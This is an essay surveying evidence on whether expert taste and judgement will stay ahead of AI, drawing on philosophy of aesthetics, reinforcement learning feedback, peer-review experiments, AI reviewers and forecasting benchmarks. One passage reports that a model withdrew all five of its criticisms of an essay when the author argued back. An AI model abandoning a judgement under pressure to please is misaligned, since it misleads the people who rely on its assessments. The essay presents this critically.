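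He argues that developers can train only what they can measure, and that nobody can measure subjective intelligence, so AI will keep improving at objective problems but not at subjective ones. His evidence is that models make no grammatical mistakes, but everything they write bores him. Three very different writers (Jasmine Sun, Erik Hoel and Sam Kriss) had recently published much the same verdict. He also occasionally asks new models to imitate his posts, and thinks they fall as far short as they did in 2022. Four people who write for a living aren't neutral judges of this, and blind tests with readers would be better evidence.

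People can say which of two answers they prefer without being able to explain why, and developers build reward models from such preferences, so the claim that nobody can measure subjective quality is too strong. If training on these preferences pushes a model towards mediocrity, the problem is the choice of raters, and a developer can look for better ones.

Mastroianni's other argument doesn't depend on measurement. He suggests that a sentence about the end of a love affair works like a recipe, because readers have to make the feeling out of their own memories. A model has no memories of that kind, so it can't feel the sentence's effect. This is a handicap, because a writer can try a sentence on herself in a second, as Saunders does with his imaginary meter, while a model has to predict how someone else would react. Still, it is possible to predict a reaction without sharing it, as dog owners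 do when they learn which food their dog prefers. A model's predictions will probably be worst for work unlike anything readers have responded to before, which includes some of the best writers' most valuable work.

### Taste that holds under pressure

In November 2026 Alberto Romero argued in The Algorithmic Bridge that taste consists much more of what a person can't stand than of what he admires. His examples are great writers disparaging each other's work. Tolstoy felt repulsion and tedium when he read *Hamlet*, Virginia Woolf thought *Ulysses* underbred, and Vladimir Nabokov admired *Ulysses* but mocked Faulkner, Hemingway and Dostoevsky. They disagreed about almost everything, but none of them would have softened a verdict to please a reader.

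Romero argues that AI companies have a commercial reason not to give their models taste. In his view, taste requires rejecting things firmly and not backing down when challenged. A product for everyone would lose customers if it did this to things they love, and AI companies need those customers, so he concludes that they will keep their models agreeable and therefore tasteless. He sent his essay to Claude Fable 5.2, which found five flaws in it but withdrew all five criticisms when he argued back.

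That test is hard to interpret, because a good judge should also give way when the objections are right. A fairer version would use valid objections half the time and bad ones the other half, to see whether the model can tell them apart. If it can't, the weakness matters well beyond literary conversation, because a judge who changes his verdict under pressure can't be relied on to decide whether to trust an experiment either.

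But Romero accepts that AI is "not intrinsically incapable" of discernment, and mentions Sydney, the quarrelsome early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. One reader commented that Romero had more or less given the formula for building an AI with taste, which is to let it have opinions. Romero's argument is about what companies will sell to the general public, so it doesn't apply to a laboratory that uses AI to direct its own experiments and gains nothing from flattery. A publisher, too, might pay for an AI first reader that disliked nearly everything.

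Intolerance isn't enough for good taste. Someone could hate most books, never change his mind and be wrong about nearly all of them. The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that a critic plainly errs by approving of one style of writing and condemning all the rest. On that view, some of the insults in Romero's collection may be lapses by people who usually had good taste.

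### Good taste as a fact and as an agreement

Hume wanted to explain how one person's taste could be better than another's if beauty exists only in the mind. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from the same barrel. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, and the other notices a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

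The key proved that there was leather and iron in the wine, but not that the wine was worse for it, which depends on how people respond to the flavour. For such questions Hume relies on "true judges", who have good sense, a delicate imagination, long practice, wide experience for comparison and no prejudice. He says that whether a particular critic has these qualities is a question of fact, even if people argue about it. But the standard of taste is the judges' joint verdict, so it is a kind of agreement. He also accepts that some differences in taste are nobody's fault; for example, a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty.

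The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains that later philosophers suspected Hume of reasoning in a circle, defining the best works as those that true judges praise and true judges as the people who praise the best works. Hume can escape the circle by using his five qualities to pick the judges. But somebody then has to decide whether a critic's imagination is delicate enough, which also takes taste.

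A machine could certainly match the wine tasters at detection. A chemist's instrument could have found the iron without liking or disliking anything, and a language model can notice that a plot is unoriginal or that a character's motive changes halfway through. A model can also learn to predict the joint verdict, and benchmarks such as Baig and colleagues' measure how well it does.

It is less clear whether a model could ever be one of the judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*, Immanuel Kant held that a judgement of taste must rest on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure and must also claim universality, which a mere personal liking doesn't. If a model feels nothing, it can't make such a judgement, even if it always picks the same works as the best critics. This follows from Kant's definition and doesn't limit how good the model's picks can be.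 If taste is instead the ability to tell which option is better, a model that matched the best critics would have it.

People would keep the authority to decide what is good. If the best critics come to admire something new, a model trained on their earlier verdicts is out of date until it learns the new ones. In research, by contrast, an experiment can prove the whole community wrong.

### A person behind the choice

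A common argument about art is that audiences value a work partly for its connection to a person who has lived through something and risked something by making it public. A model has no life to draw on and nothing to lose, so its work lacks that part of the value, even if nobody could tell it from a person's. The argument generalises from cases like two identically worded letters of condolence, one that a friend struggled over for an evening and one that a model wrote in a second. Most people would keep only the friend's. Mastroianni seems to have felt this lack when talking to an AI, which he compares with noticing that someone who used to care about you is now only humouring you.

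The history of forgery offers some support for this view. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius hailed *The Supper at Emmaus* as a masterpiece by Vermeer, and a museum in Rotterdam acquired it. In 1945 Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it himself, and its reputation collapsed, although the painting hadn't changed. People had admired it partly as Vermeer's achievement, so learning that he hadn't painted it gave them a reason other than snobbery to think less of it.

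Hume partly supports both sides. He writes that we choose a favourite author as we choose a friend, because our temperaments are similar. But he also tells critics to forget any friendship or enmity with the author when they judge a work meant for the public. Together, these remarks suggest that a reader's tie to an author can explain why the reader loves a book without making the book any better.

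A choice can have the same kind of value. If a friend recommends a novel, you may want to read it because she picked it for you, even if a computer could have found one you would enjoy more. This is the argument that still holds as AI improves, because it doesn't depend on machines choosing badly. Chess suggests that such value can last, since people still follow human champions even though engines overtook them long ago.

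However, this argument is no longer about ability. Your friend doesn't need to be among the best few per cent of readers for her choice to matter to you, so the argument can't explain why top experts are ahead of AI or how long they will stay ahead. It is also weak in research, because few patients would think less of an effective drug if they heard that software had picked the compound. Having something at stake may make people choose more carefully, but that would be a difference in ability and should show up in the quality of their choices. The value of a human choice also depends on people knowing who chose. For example, if a magazine editor secretly let a model pick the stories, subscribers might go on admiring her taste for years.

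## The view that the gap lasts where feedback is scarce

Experts could stay ahead of AI for a long time even if machines are capable of learning everything about taste. To train a model to choose well, developers have to find out when it has chosen well. In some kinds of work, that takes years, costs a lot or leaves people disagreeing about whether the choice was good. People with this middle position agree with Sutton that learning works, but they expect models to overtake experts quickly where someone can check the result and slowly elsewhere.

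### Why checking matters so much

A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei based a prediction about AI on this difference. Some tasks take about as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Others take longer to check. Anyone can suggest eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for most people. Many research ideas also take much longer to test than to suggest.

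Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task is easiest to check when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the results closely track quality and rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them. People can sometimes make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. For example, reading a program for errors is tedious, but a good set of tests quickly finds most of them.

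Karpathy puts the same idea in terms of practice in *Verifiability*. A model can practise a task if it can start again each time, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic score for each. Otherwise, he thinks developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills from other tasks carry over.

Reinforcement learning depends on checking answers because the model learns from differences between their scores. In one common method, a model writes a batch of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose 4 out of 16 pass. The average is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below, and training makes answers like the passes more likely. If all 16 fail, every answer is average and the model learns nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes finding rare successes as a main difficulty of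 training on checkable tasks. With taste, the problem is that every answer can pass. If a magazine editor has 16 acceptable openings, a program that checks facts, grammar and length gives them all a 1, and the model again learns nothing about which is best.

Developers can use a reward model as the judge instead, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that it costs more to run and, unlike a set of tests, can be swayed by flattery. It also makes more mistakes. In Baig and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5 judged pairs of research proposals correctly 60% of the time. At that rate, a majority vote would need about 65 independent verdicts on the same pair to be right 95% of the time. At 77%, their estimate for a human researcher, it would need about seven. Adding real judges improves accuracy less than this, because copies of one model, or people from one field, tend to make the same mistakes.

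### Does the evidence fit?

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But he also says that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check, so his evidence includes few hard-to-check tasks to compare them with.

Jaffe and Sherburn made a more direct comparison by hiding the scoring function in four of their tasks, so the models knew their work would be scored but not how. Claude Opus 5.0 needed slightly less computing time than the best human attempt to reach the same result when it could see the scores, and nearly twice as much when it couldn't. The weaker Opus 4.5 lost a similar proportion of its efficiency. With only four tasks, both drops could be due to chance. The experts also never tried the tasks without scores, so they might have done worse too.

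The models also partly made up for the missing feedback by building their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often built these from public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the final score poorly. Making a good substitute for missing feedback takes judgement, and if models keep getting better at it, scarce feedback will protect experts' lead less than this view suggests.

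Skills might also carry over from tasks that developers can check to those they can't. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that he expects this. Early language models learned from narrow collections such as fan fiction and did badly on other kinds of text until developers trained them on a broad sample of the web. Amodei thinks the same is happening with reinforcement learning as it expands from mathematics contests to code and many other tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, mostly agrees, and adds that a task nobody can check as a whole may consist of parts that somebody can check.

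So far the transfer looks incomplete. In *The short age of dragon riders* (2026), the physicist Antoine Tilloy judges that the best public models are better than most theoretical physicists, himself included, at most technical work, but still worse than the best researchers at coming up with good questions and getting out of dead ends. He doesn't expect this gap to last, because reinforcement learning isn't limited by the supply of human data. The supply of checkable tasks does limit it, however. In experiments on small models, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training with only a checker soon stopped improving answers to open-ended questions, and that further gains needed a reward model.

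### When people's intuition deserves trust

Psychologists had already asked when people can learn good judgement from experience. Gary Klein studied experts with impressive intuition, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse, while Daniel Kahneman's experiments mostly showed intuition going wrong. The two expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular, with stable links between signs a person could notice and what happens next, and the person needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise develops only under particular conditions such as these.

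Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test showed it, but couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and worked out which signs they were using, some of which weren't in the medical literature. The researchers then used the signs to train new nurses. So some tacit knowledge remains unwritten only because nobody has tried hard enough to write it down.

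Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. A powerful professor can do something similar by giving a favourite idea the best students and most of the money, then taking its success as proof of good taste.

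Professionals often meet the conditions in only part of their work. An auditor may judge unpaid invoices well but be poor at spotting fraud. The table therefore lists parts of a job separately where the conditions differ. Its ratings are rough, and the last column gives the scarce-feedback view's prediction.

| Work | Is it regular? | When people learn if they chose well | Predicted expert edge |
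|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | At the end of each game | None |
| Code | Mostly | Seconds for tests, years for a design that must adapt | Lasts only in large-scale design |
| Drug discovery | Partly | Days for a laboratory test, years for a trial in patients | Lasts in choosing which diseases and mechanisms to target |
| Choosing research topics | Unclear | Years or decades, with luck mixed in | Lasts longest, if it is real |
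| Literary editing | Partly, though readers' tastes change | Days for an author's reaction, a year or more for sales | Lasts, especially for unusual work |

A developer could ask a model to judge thousands of drafts, but this may not make editing easier to train than the table suggests. In Patel's *Grant Sanderson*, Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, suspects that models can tell a mediocre student essay from an excellent one, but not an excellent student essay from something people would choose to read. If he is right, the model would fail as a judge at the level where top editors are better.

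Choosing research topics is an extreme case of scarce feedback. In the eighteenth century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange looked for a formula for solving fifth-degree equations and thought the answer lay in the symmetries of their solutions. He didn't find one, and Niels Henrik Abel later proved that no general formula exists. Évariste Galois saw that the symmetries led to a much more general theory, but the French academy rejected his work and he died in a duel in 1832. Several decades passed before Camille Jordan turned his ideas into something like modern group theory, which physicists used in the twentieth century to predict the existence of quarks. A training program that rewarded solved problems would have rewarded Abel's proof but not Lagrange's work on symmetries.

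A program that rewarded accurate predictions could have made the even worse mistake of rejecting Copernicus's model, in which the planets move in circles round the Sun. Patel points out in *Terence Tao* that this model was at first less accurate than Ptolemy's, which put the Earth at the centre. Sanderson suggests rewarding theories that explain a lot with few concepts, which a program could score without waiting a century, though he doesn't think this would be easy.

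Experts, like models, do worse when a field lacks regular patterns. Kahneman and Klein note that simple formulas usually beat people in very unpredictable environments, because a formula applies weak clues consistently. Experts can therefore keep an edge only where a field is regular enough for people to learn from but provides too little usable feedback to train a model.

### How people could learn taste from so little feedback

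It is hard to see how people learn to choose research topics. A researcher who starts one project a year will have about 40 results by retirement, and each depends partly on luck and on how well the team did the work. This is much less feedback than Kahneman and Klein's conditions seem to require. Either research taste is largely an illusion, or people learn from something besides the results of their own choices.

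People may learn more than models do from each example. Someone who took in 30,000 words a day for 50 years would reach about 550 million, while developers train models on trillions. Amodei accepts this difference but doubts that it matters. He thinks evolution gave people a head start that models have to acquire in training, and that a trained model adapts well to whatever is in its *context*, the text it can consult while working. A context of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) holds about 75 papers of 10,000 words. If Amodei is right, a longer memory or access to a laboratory's private files should help a model about as much as it would help a new doctoral student. If models are slow learners, it should help them less.

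Apprenticeship also gives people far more feedback than a count of finished projects suggests. A student who proposes an experiment in the morning can hear the supervisor's objections by the afternoon, and one correction each working day adds up to about 900 over a four-year doctorate. The supervisor's opinion substitutes for a result that might not arrive for years. But the supervisor also had to learn from someone, so real results must at some point correct the judgement being passed down. This could happen when a whole line of research fails and its supporters stop attracting students. A field might then pass on more knowledge about choosing problems than anyone could gain in one career.

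If this is how people learn taste, memory alone wouldn't help a model much. Comments on drafts, referees' reports and recordings of laboratory meetings would help, though the model would also pick up its teachers' prejudices. Citations are a public substitute for such records, and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses them as a training signal. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) objects that citations take years to accumulate and partly reflect a journal's prestige and the authors' connections.

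Supervisors may also have private information, such as that one student is careless, a rival group is about to publish, or somebody tried the obvious method five years ago and gave up. If this explains the expert edge, a model given access to the laboratory's email and notebooks should improve immediately, without further training. Zhong and colleagues found evidence against this. The models' knowledge covered much of a field's literature and its general directions, but they seldom arrived at the specific approaches that researchers took, even with richer context. Giving models a laboratory's unpublished files would be a stronger test. Private information also can't explain why Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, because the reasons for repeating one are common knowledge.

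Jaffe and Sherburn's main result is harder to interpret. They wrote their tasks from scratch, so nobody had inside knowledge of earlier attempts, and the best model beat the experts. You would expect this if private information were the experts' main advantage. But the tasks also gave quick, clear scores, so the result fits the scarce-feedback view just as well.

Failures may matter most in building taste. Published papers mostly report what worked, but a researcher who spent a year on an effect that turned out to be a programming error will check for such errors from then on. Models usually start a new job without memory of the last one. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he has argued for a year and a half that lacking such basic abilities makes models less productive. If taste comes from remembered failures, a model with a lasting memory should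 improve gradually as it works, and another laboratory's files would help only if reading about a failure teaches as much as having one. Newer models seem better at building on their own attempts within a single job. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs found an improvement in the last quarter of the computing time, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

A developer could test these explanations by giving one copy of a model a lasting memory, another a laboratory's files, and a third neither, then comparing their choices over a year. If the copy with the files improved early, that would point to private information, while slow improvement in the copy with memory would point to learning from failures. If the files helped only after the developer trained the model on the supervisors' corrections, apprenticeship would be the better explanation. The answer affects how long experts are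 likely to stay ahead, because a company can buy or record missing information, but a model that learns too little from each example needs a better way of learning. The test would face the same shortage of feedback, because the developer would still need to know which copy had chosen best.

### What would refute the view

Supporters could defend this view against almost any evidence. If AI masters a task, they can say the task was easy to check after all, and if a model fails despite plenty of data, they can say the field wasn't regular. To make a testable prediction, they have to rank tasks by how easy they are to check before anyone sees how models perform on them.

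A large gain in taste without new feedback would count heavily against this view. Suppose a developer trained its next model with more text, more computation and more mathematics and code, but no new information about which research ideas are good. If the model's score on Baig and colleagues' proposals rose from 60% to 77%, skill from checkable work would have carried over to judging research ideas, and experts wouldn't keep their lead for long just because feedback is scarce. To confirm this, outsiders would need to know what was in the training data, which companies rarely reveal.

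The view would also be wrong if models got plenty of feedback on a task that skilled people do reliably well, and still didn't improve. Flashcards would be an easy way to test this. A good card has to bring back the right memory months later, and Patel recounts that Andy Matuschak and a collaborator tried several ways to make models write good ones, including reinforcement learning, without much success. Patel thinks models are bad at imagining what will be in a reader's mind. If the scarce-feedback view is right, the models failed because nobody told them which cards worked. Flashcard programs record whether users remember each card, so a developer could train a model on millions of these records. If its cards were still much worse than a good teacher's, a lack of feedback couldn't be the reason.

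## The view that expert judgement was never as good as it looked

Psychologists have doubted since the 1950s that the best experts choose well, which most people on both sides of this debate take for granted. When psychologists compared experts' judgements with what happened later, or asked two experts about the same case, the experts often did worse than their reputations suggested. A professor famous for picking good problems may have excellent taste, or may have entered a field just before it boomed. It is hard to tell which afterwards, because people remember the choice that succeeded and forget the equally confident ones that failed. So a model's choice may not be wrong when it differs from a famous expert's.

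### Clinicians and formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which collected about 20 studies of predictions such as whether a student would pass a course or a prisoner would break parole. The studies compared the opinion of a professional who had studied the case with the result a clerk got by putting a few facts into a formula. The formula did at least as well as the professional in all but one of the studies.

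Later reviews reached the same conclusion with much more data. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 63, professionals in 8, and the other 65 were roughly ties. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and a 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues put the advantage at about 13%. Both advantages are modest, but the formulas had far less information and cost almost nothing to use.

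The psychologist Lewis Goldberg found part of the reason. He had 29 clinicians diagnose 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from their personality-test scores, then fitted a simple formula to predict each clinician's answers. For most of the 29, the formula diagnosed the patients more accurately than the clinician did. It weighted the scores much as the clinician did, but always gave the same answer for the same scores, whereas a person's answer also depends on tiredness, mood and the previous patient. Even the best clinician got 67% of the diagnoses right, while a formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others got 70%.

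Goldberg's result matters for AI because it suggests that a model trained on an expert's choices can do better than the expert, which people often assume is impossible. The model can do this without learning anything the expert doesn't know, as long as the expert's mistakes are mostly random. If a magazine editor picks the better of two openings 80% of the time, and errs only when she is distracted, a model trained on her choices could in principle pick correctly more often than she does. But if she dislikes all openings with dialogue, the model will learn that bias too, and only readers' reactions could correct it.

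Formulas also depend on expert judgement more than these contests suggest. Someone had to choose which facts to include, and the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that people are much better at choosing what to look at than at combining it. Knowing what to look at is a large part of research taste. Meehl pointed out that a formula can't allow for rare facts. If it predicts that a professor will go to the cinema this week, and he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows about the leg will make a better prediction. But professionals who may overrule a formula tend to find too many such exceptions and make its predictions worse. A language model can take account of rare facts it reads about, such as the broken leg, but it may give them too much weight, as people do.

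### Political experts

From 1984 to 2003 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probabilities of future events. He collected about 82,000 forecasts, many of them on questions with three options, such as whether a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same. As a group, the experts were only slightly more accurate than someone who gave every option the same chance, and less accurate than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists in a region did about as well as people who followed it in a good newspaper. Events that the experts called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen.

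Tetlock did find that some experts forecast better than others. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own specialty. Those who drew on many sources and readily changed their minds did better, though still not as well as good statistical models. The experts whom journalists consulted most were less accurate than their obscure colleagues, perhaps because confident stories make better television than caveats. Fame was therefore a poor way to identify the best forecasters in the study.

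In most fields, no one has systematically checked experts' judgements against outcomes, as Philip Tetlock did with political forecasts. Editors and supervisors could also owe their standing to confidence and good stories, although they do see what happens to some of the work they choose.

### When two committees judge the same papers

Researchers can test judgement without waiting for outcomes by having two groups of experts judge the same work. The organisers of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, did this in 2014 with about a tenth of the submitted papers. Two committees reviewed each paper independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other accepted 44, but they had only 22 in common.

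The conference had grown more than fivefold by 2021, when its organisers repeated the experiment and got similar results. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, found that committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. One set of committees accepted 206 papers and the other accepted 195, with 99 in common. Choosing the same numbers at random would have given an overlap of about 45, so the reviewers did better than chance, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee.

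The two sets of committees agreed least about the best papers. The conference gives its most promising papers a talk or a special mention. One set chose 29 papers for this and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three, when chance alone would have produced about one. The numbers are small, and the choice also depends on what might interest a broad audience. Still, the low agreement matters because choosing outstanding papers from good ones takes more taste than rejecting bad ones.

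Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for some reviewers being harsher than others, about half of the variation in scores reflected a view of the paper that other reviewers would share, and half reflected the individual reviewer's opinion. They also looked up how often the 2014 papers had been cited seven years later. Higher scores didn't predict more citations among accepted papers (the correlation was 0.05), but they did among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Part of this difference may be an effect of selection, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and it is hard to find a correlation within such a narrow range. Citations are also a rough measure of quality.

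Reviewers can disagree without any of them being wrong. One may care most about rigour and another about new ideas, and a conference may want both. Cortes and Lawrence warn that committees could agree perfectly simply by accepting the papers with the most references. But disagreement does limit how much any one verdict can mean. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention a survey in which even co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time over which was better. AI safety researchers disagree about research proposals too.

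These experiments can't show whether a few reviewers have superb taste. NeurIPS had more than 8,000 reviewers in 2021. If 3% of them were outstanding, about 91% of randomly chosen three-person committees would have had none. A lone outstanding reviewer on one of the other committees could be outvoted by the other two members. To find the outstanding reviewers, the organisers would have to track each person's scores for years and compare them with what became of the papers.

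### AI reviews against human ones

If ordinary peer review is this unreliable, an AI reviewer might not need outstanding judgement to do better. In 2026 Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University tested this on rapidPeer, a service run by King's institute that pays academics to review draft papers before they go to a journal. Editors of major journals had reportedly told them that its reviews were among the best they had seen. According to Inside Higher Ed, King expected to find good reasons to keep human reviewers, but now says the service will have to change.

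King and Worthington took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from 2019 to 2026, in subjects ranging from statistics to purely qualitative research. For each, they had a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus review the same paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each pair using rapidPeer's own criteria and picked the AI review every time. Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of their verdicts, or 26 out of 30 if each editor judged all ten. The AI reviews had higher average ratings in all seven areas on the form, including methods, theory and the handling of sources.

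The 100% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model was the judge. Models tend to rate their own output, or text like it, above better work by others, a bias called *self-preference*. King and Worthington reduced the problem by using a different company's model as the judge, but models from different companies still write similarly. The editors don't have this bias, and 26 out of 30 is far too many to be explained by luck. But they saw only ten pairs, which is too few to show how often an AI review would beat a good human one across so many subjects.

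The political scientist Paul Musgrave raises the more serious objection that the judges never saw the papers, so they could tell whether a review was clear, thorough and well organised, but not whether its criticisms were true. He also complains that King and Worthington didn't test whether the judges preferred the AI reviews for their form or their substance. They could have had a model rewrite the human reviews in its own style, without adding any new points, and checked whether the rewritten reviews started to win.

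Musgrave also dislikes the fixed scoring form. A reviewer who covers all seven areas will score well on it, but one who writes a single page explaining why the central idea can't work may score badly, even though an editor would learn more from that page. Knowing which criticism matters most is the part of reviewing that needs taste, and the form gives it little weight. Musgrave had Claude Opus 5.5 review King and Worthington's paper, and it made several of his criticisms, including that the paper generalised too far from a small sample. He found the review useful, which arguably supports part of King and Worthington's case, but he still doesn't want AI to replace human judgement.

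*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that avoids most of these problems. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own subfields, all from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had backed it up. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three criteria 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper.

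However, between 14% and 18% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were wrong or unclear, depending on the model, compared with 8% for the best human reviewers. King and Worthington's judges would have struggled to notice this without the papers in front of them. Kim and colleagues also limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers could write as many as they liked. People who list every small problem lower their average rating. The best human reviewers received 544 fully positive ratings in total, and GPT-5.2 received 259. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's as equal to or better than the best human review in 49% of cases. The best of about three reviewers is good, but usually some way short of the top few per cent of reviewers.

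Experts in the same subfield mostly agree about whether a criticism is correct but often disagree about how much it matters. On 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms. The two agreed 86% of the time about correctness, but only 60% of the time about whether a criticism was significant, marginal or unimportant. Some of the gap arises because the question about importance had three options instead of two and because most criticisms were correct, but a gap remains after a standard correction for chance (0.82 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement).

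AI's advantage is clearest at finding errors. In a 1998 study summarised in VEITHsymposium slides, reviewers missed two thirds of the major errors planted in a fake manuscript, and 68% didn't notice that its results didn't support its conclusions. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers found an average of 27% of the errors planted in reports of medical trials. A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California recently gave the same reports to 15 language models, and Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had asked the human reviewers to list every error, and some probably stopped once they had a good reason to reject the paper. The models also had the benefit of reporting standards that didn't exist in 2008. Even so, a reviewer who stops early may miss an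 error that would have changed a treatment.

### Forecasters who really were better

After his discouraging study of political experts, Tetlock went looking for people who were good at prediction. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency started a forecasting tournament, and Tetlock entered a team he ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a country leaving the euro by a certain date. At the end of each year, Tetlock and Mellers called the most accurate 2% *superforecasters*.

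The usual way to score such forecasts is the *Brier score*, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't.

When a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, the squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, whatever the outcome. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it means that over many questions forecasters score best by giving the probabilities they actually believe.

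About 70% of superforecasters kept their place from one year to the next. If they had only been lucky, they would have fallen back to the average the following year, since any large tournament has a top 2% even when everyone is guessing. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Some of this came from working in teams with other superforecasters, and they may also have tried harder once they had the title. This is still the best evidence in any field without fixed rules that a small minority judges much better than everyone else, and Tetlock could find them only because he had scored everyone's forecasts.

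Superforecasters kept their lead over AI until 2026. ForecastBench is a public test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025 its best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against the superforecasters' 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Those scores are roughly equivalent to missing by 32 and 28 percentage points on every question. The institute expected the models to catch up in late 2026. In April 2026 superforecasters still had a clear lead on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. By July several AI systems' scores were too close to the superforecasters' to say which was better, and one system, from the company Cassi, ranked above them on the market questions, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

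Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024. Those forecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their answers, although earlier experiments had found that teams do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but the institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable every month. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

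Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems copy the betting odds. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price, and one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares every entrant with simply repeating that price. ForecastBench had tested 527 entrants by August, including the superforecasters, and none could reliably beat repeating the price. On these questions, then, neither the superforecasters nor the AI systems have shown much judgement of their own.

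In early 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus had ten professional forecasters and many AI systems answer the same 99 questions, and hid the professionals' answers so that nobody could copy them. It then combined the forecasts on each side. The AI team scored 1.25 points below the professionals on accuracy, with a 95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. A year earlier it had been 20 points behind. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every AI system. Teams can be closer in accuracy than their members are because combining forecasts cancels some individual errors.

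AI systems did better still over the summer. In July forecasters on Metaculus gave AI a 15% chance of winning the site's summer tournament, the Metaculus Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. One man built the winning system in less than 150 hours. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, the tournament had only about 50 questions, and none was about anything more than four months away. It is now hard to argue that top forecasters still have an edge on questions about the next few months, but nobody has had time to find out whether they have one on questions about the next ten years.

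Experts may also keep an advantage over AI on conditional questions, such as how much a particular election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. These questions are closer to the decisions that governments and companies face. Specialists consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still worse at them than top superforecasters, but they were waiting for better measurements.

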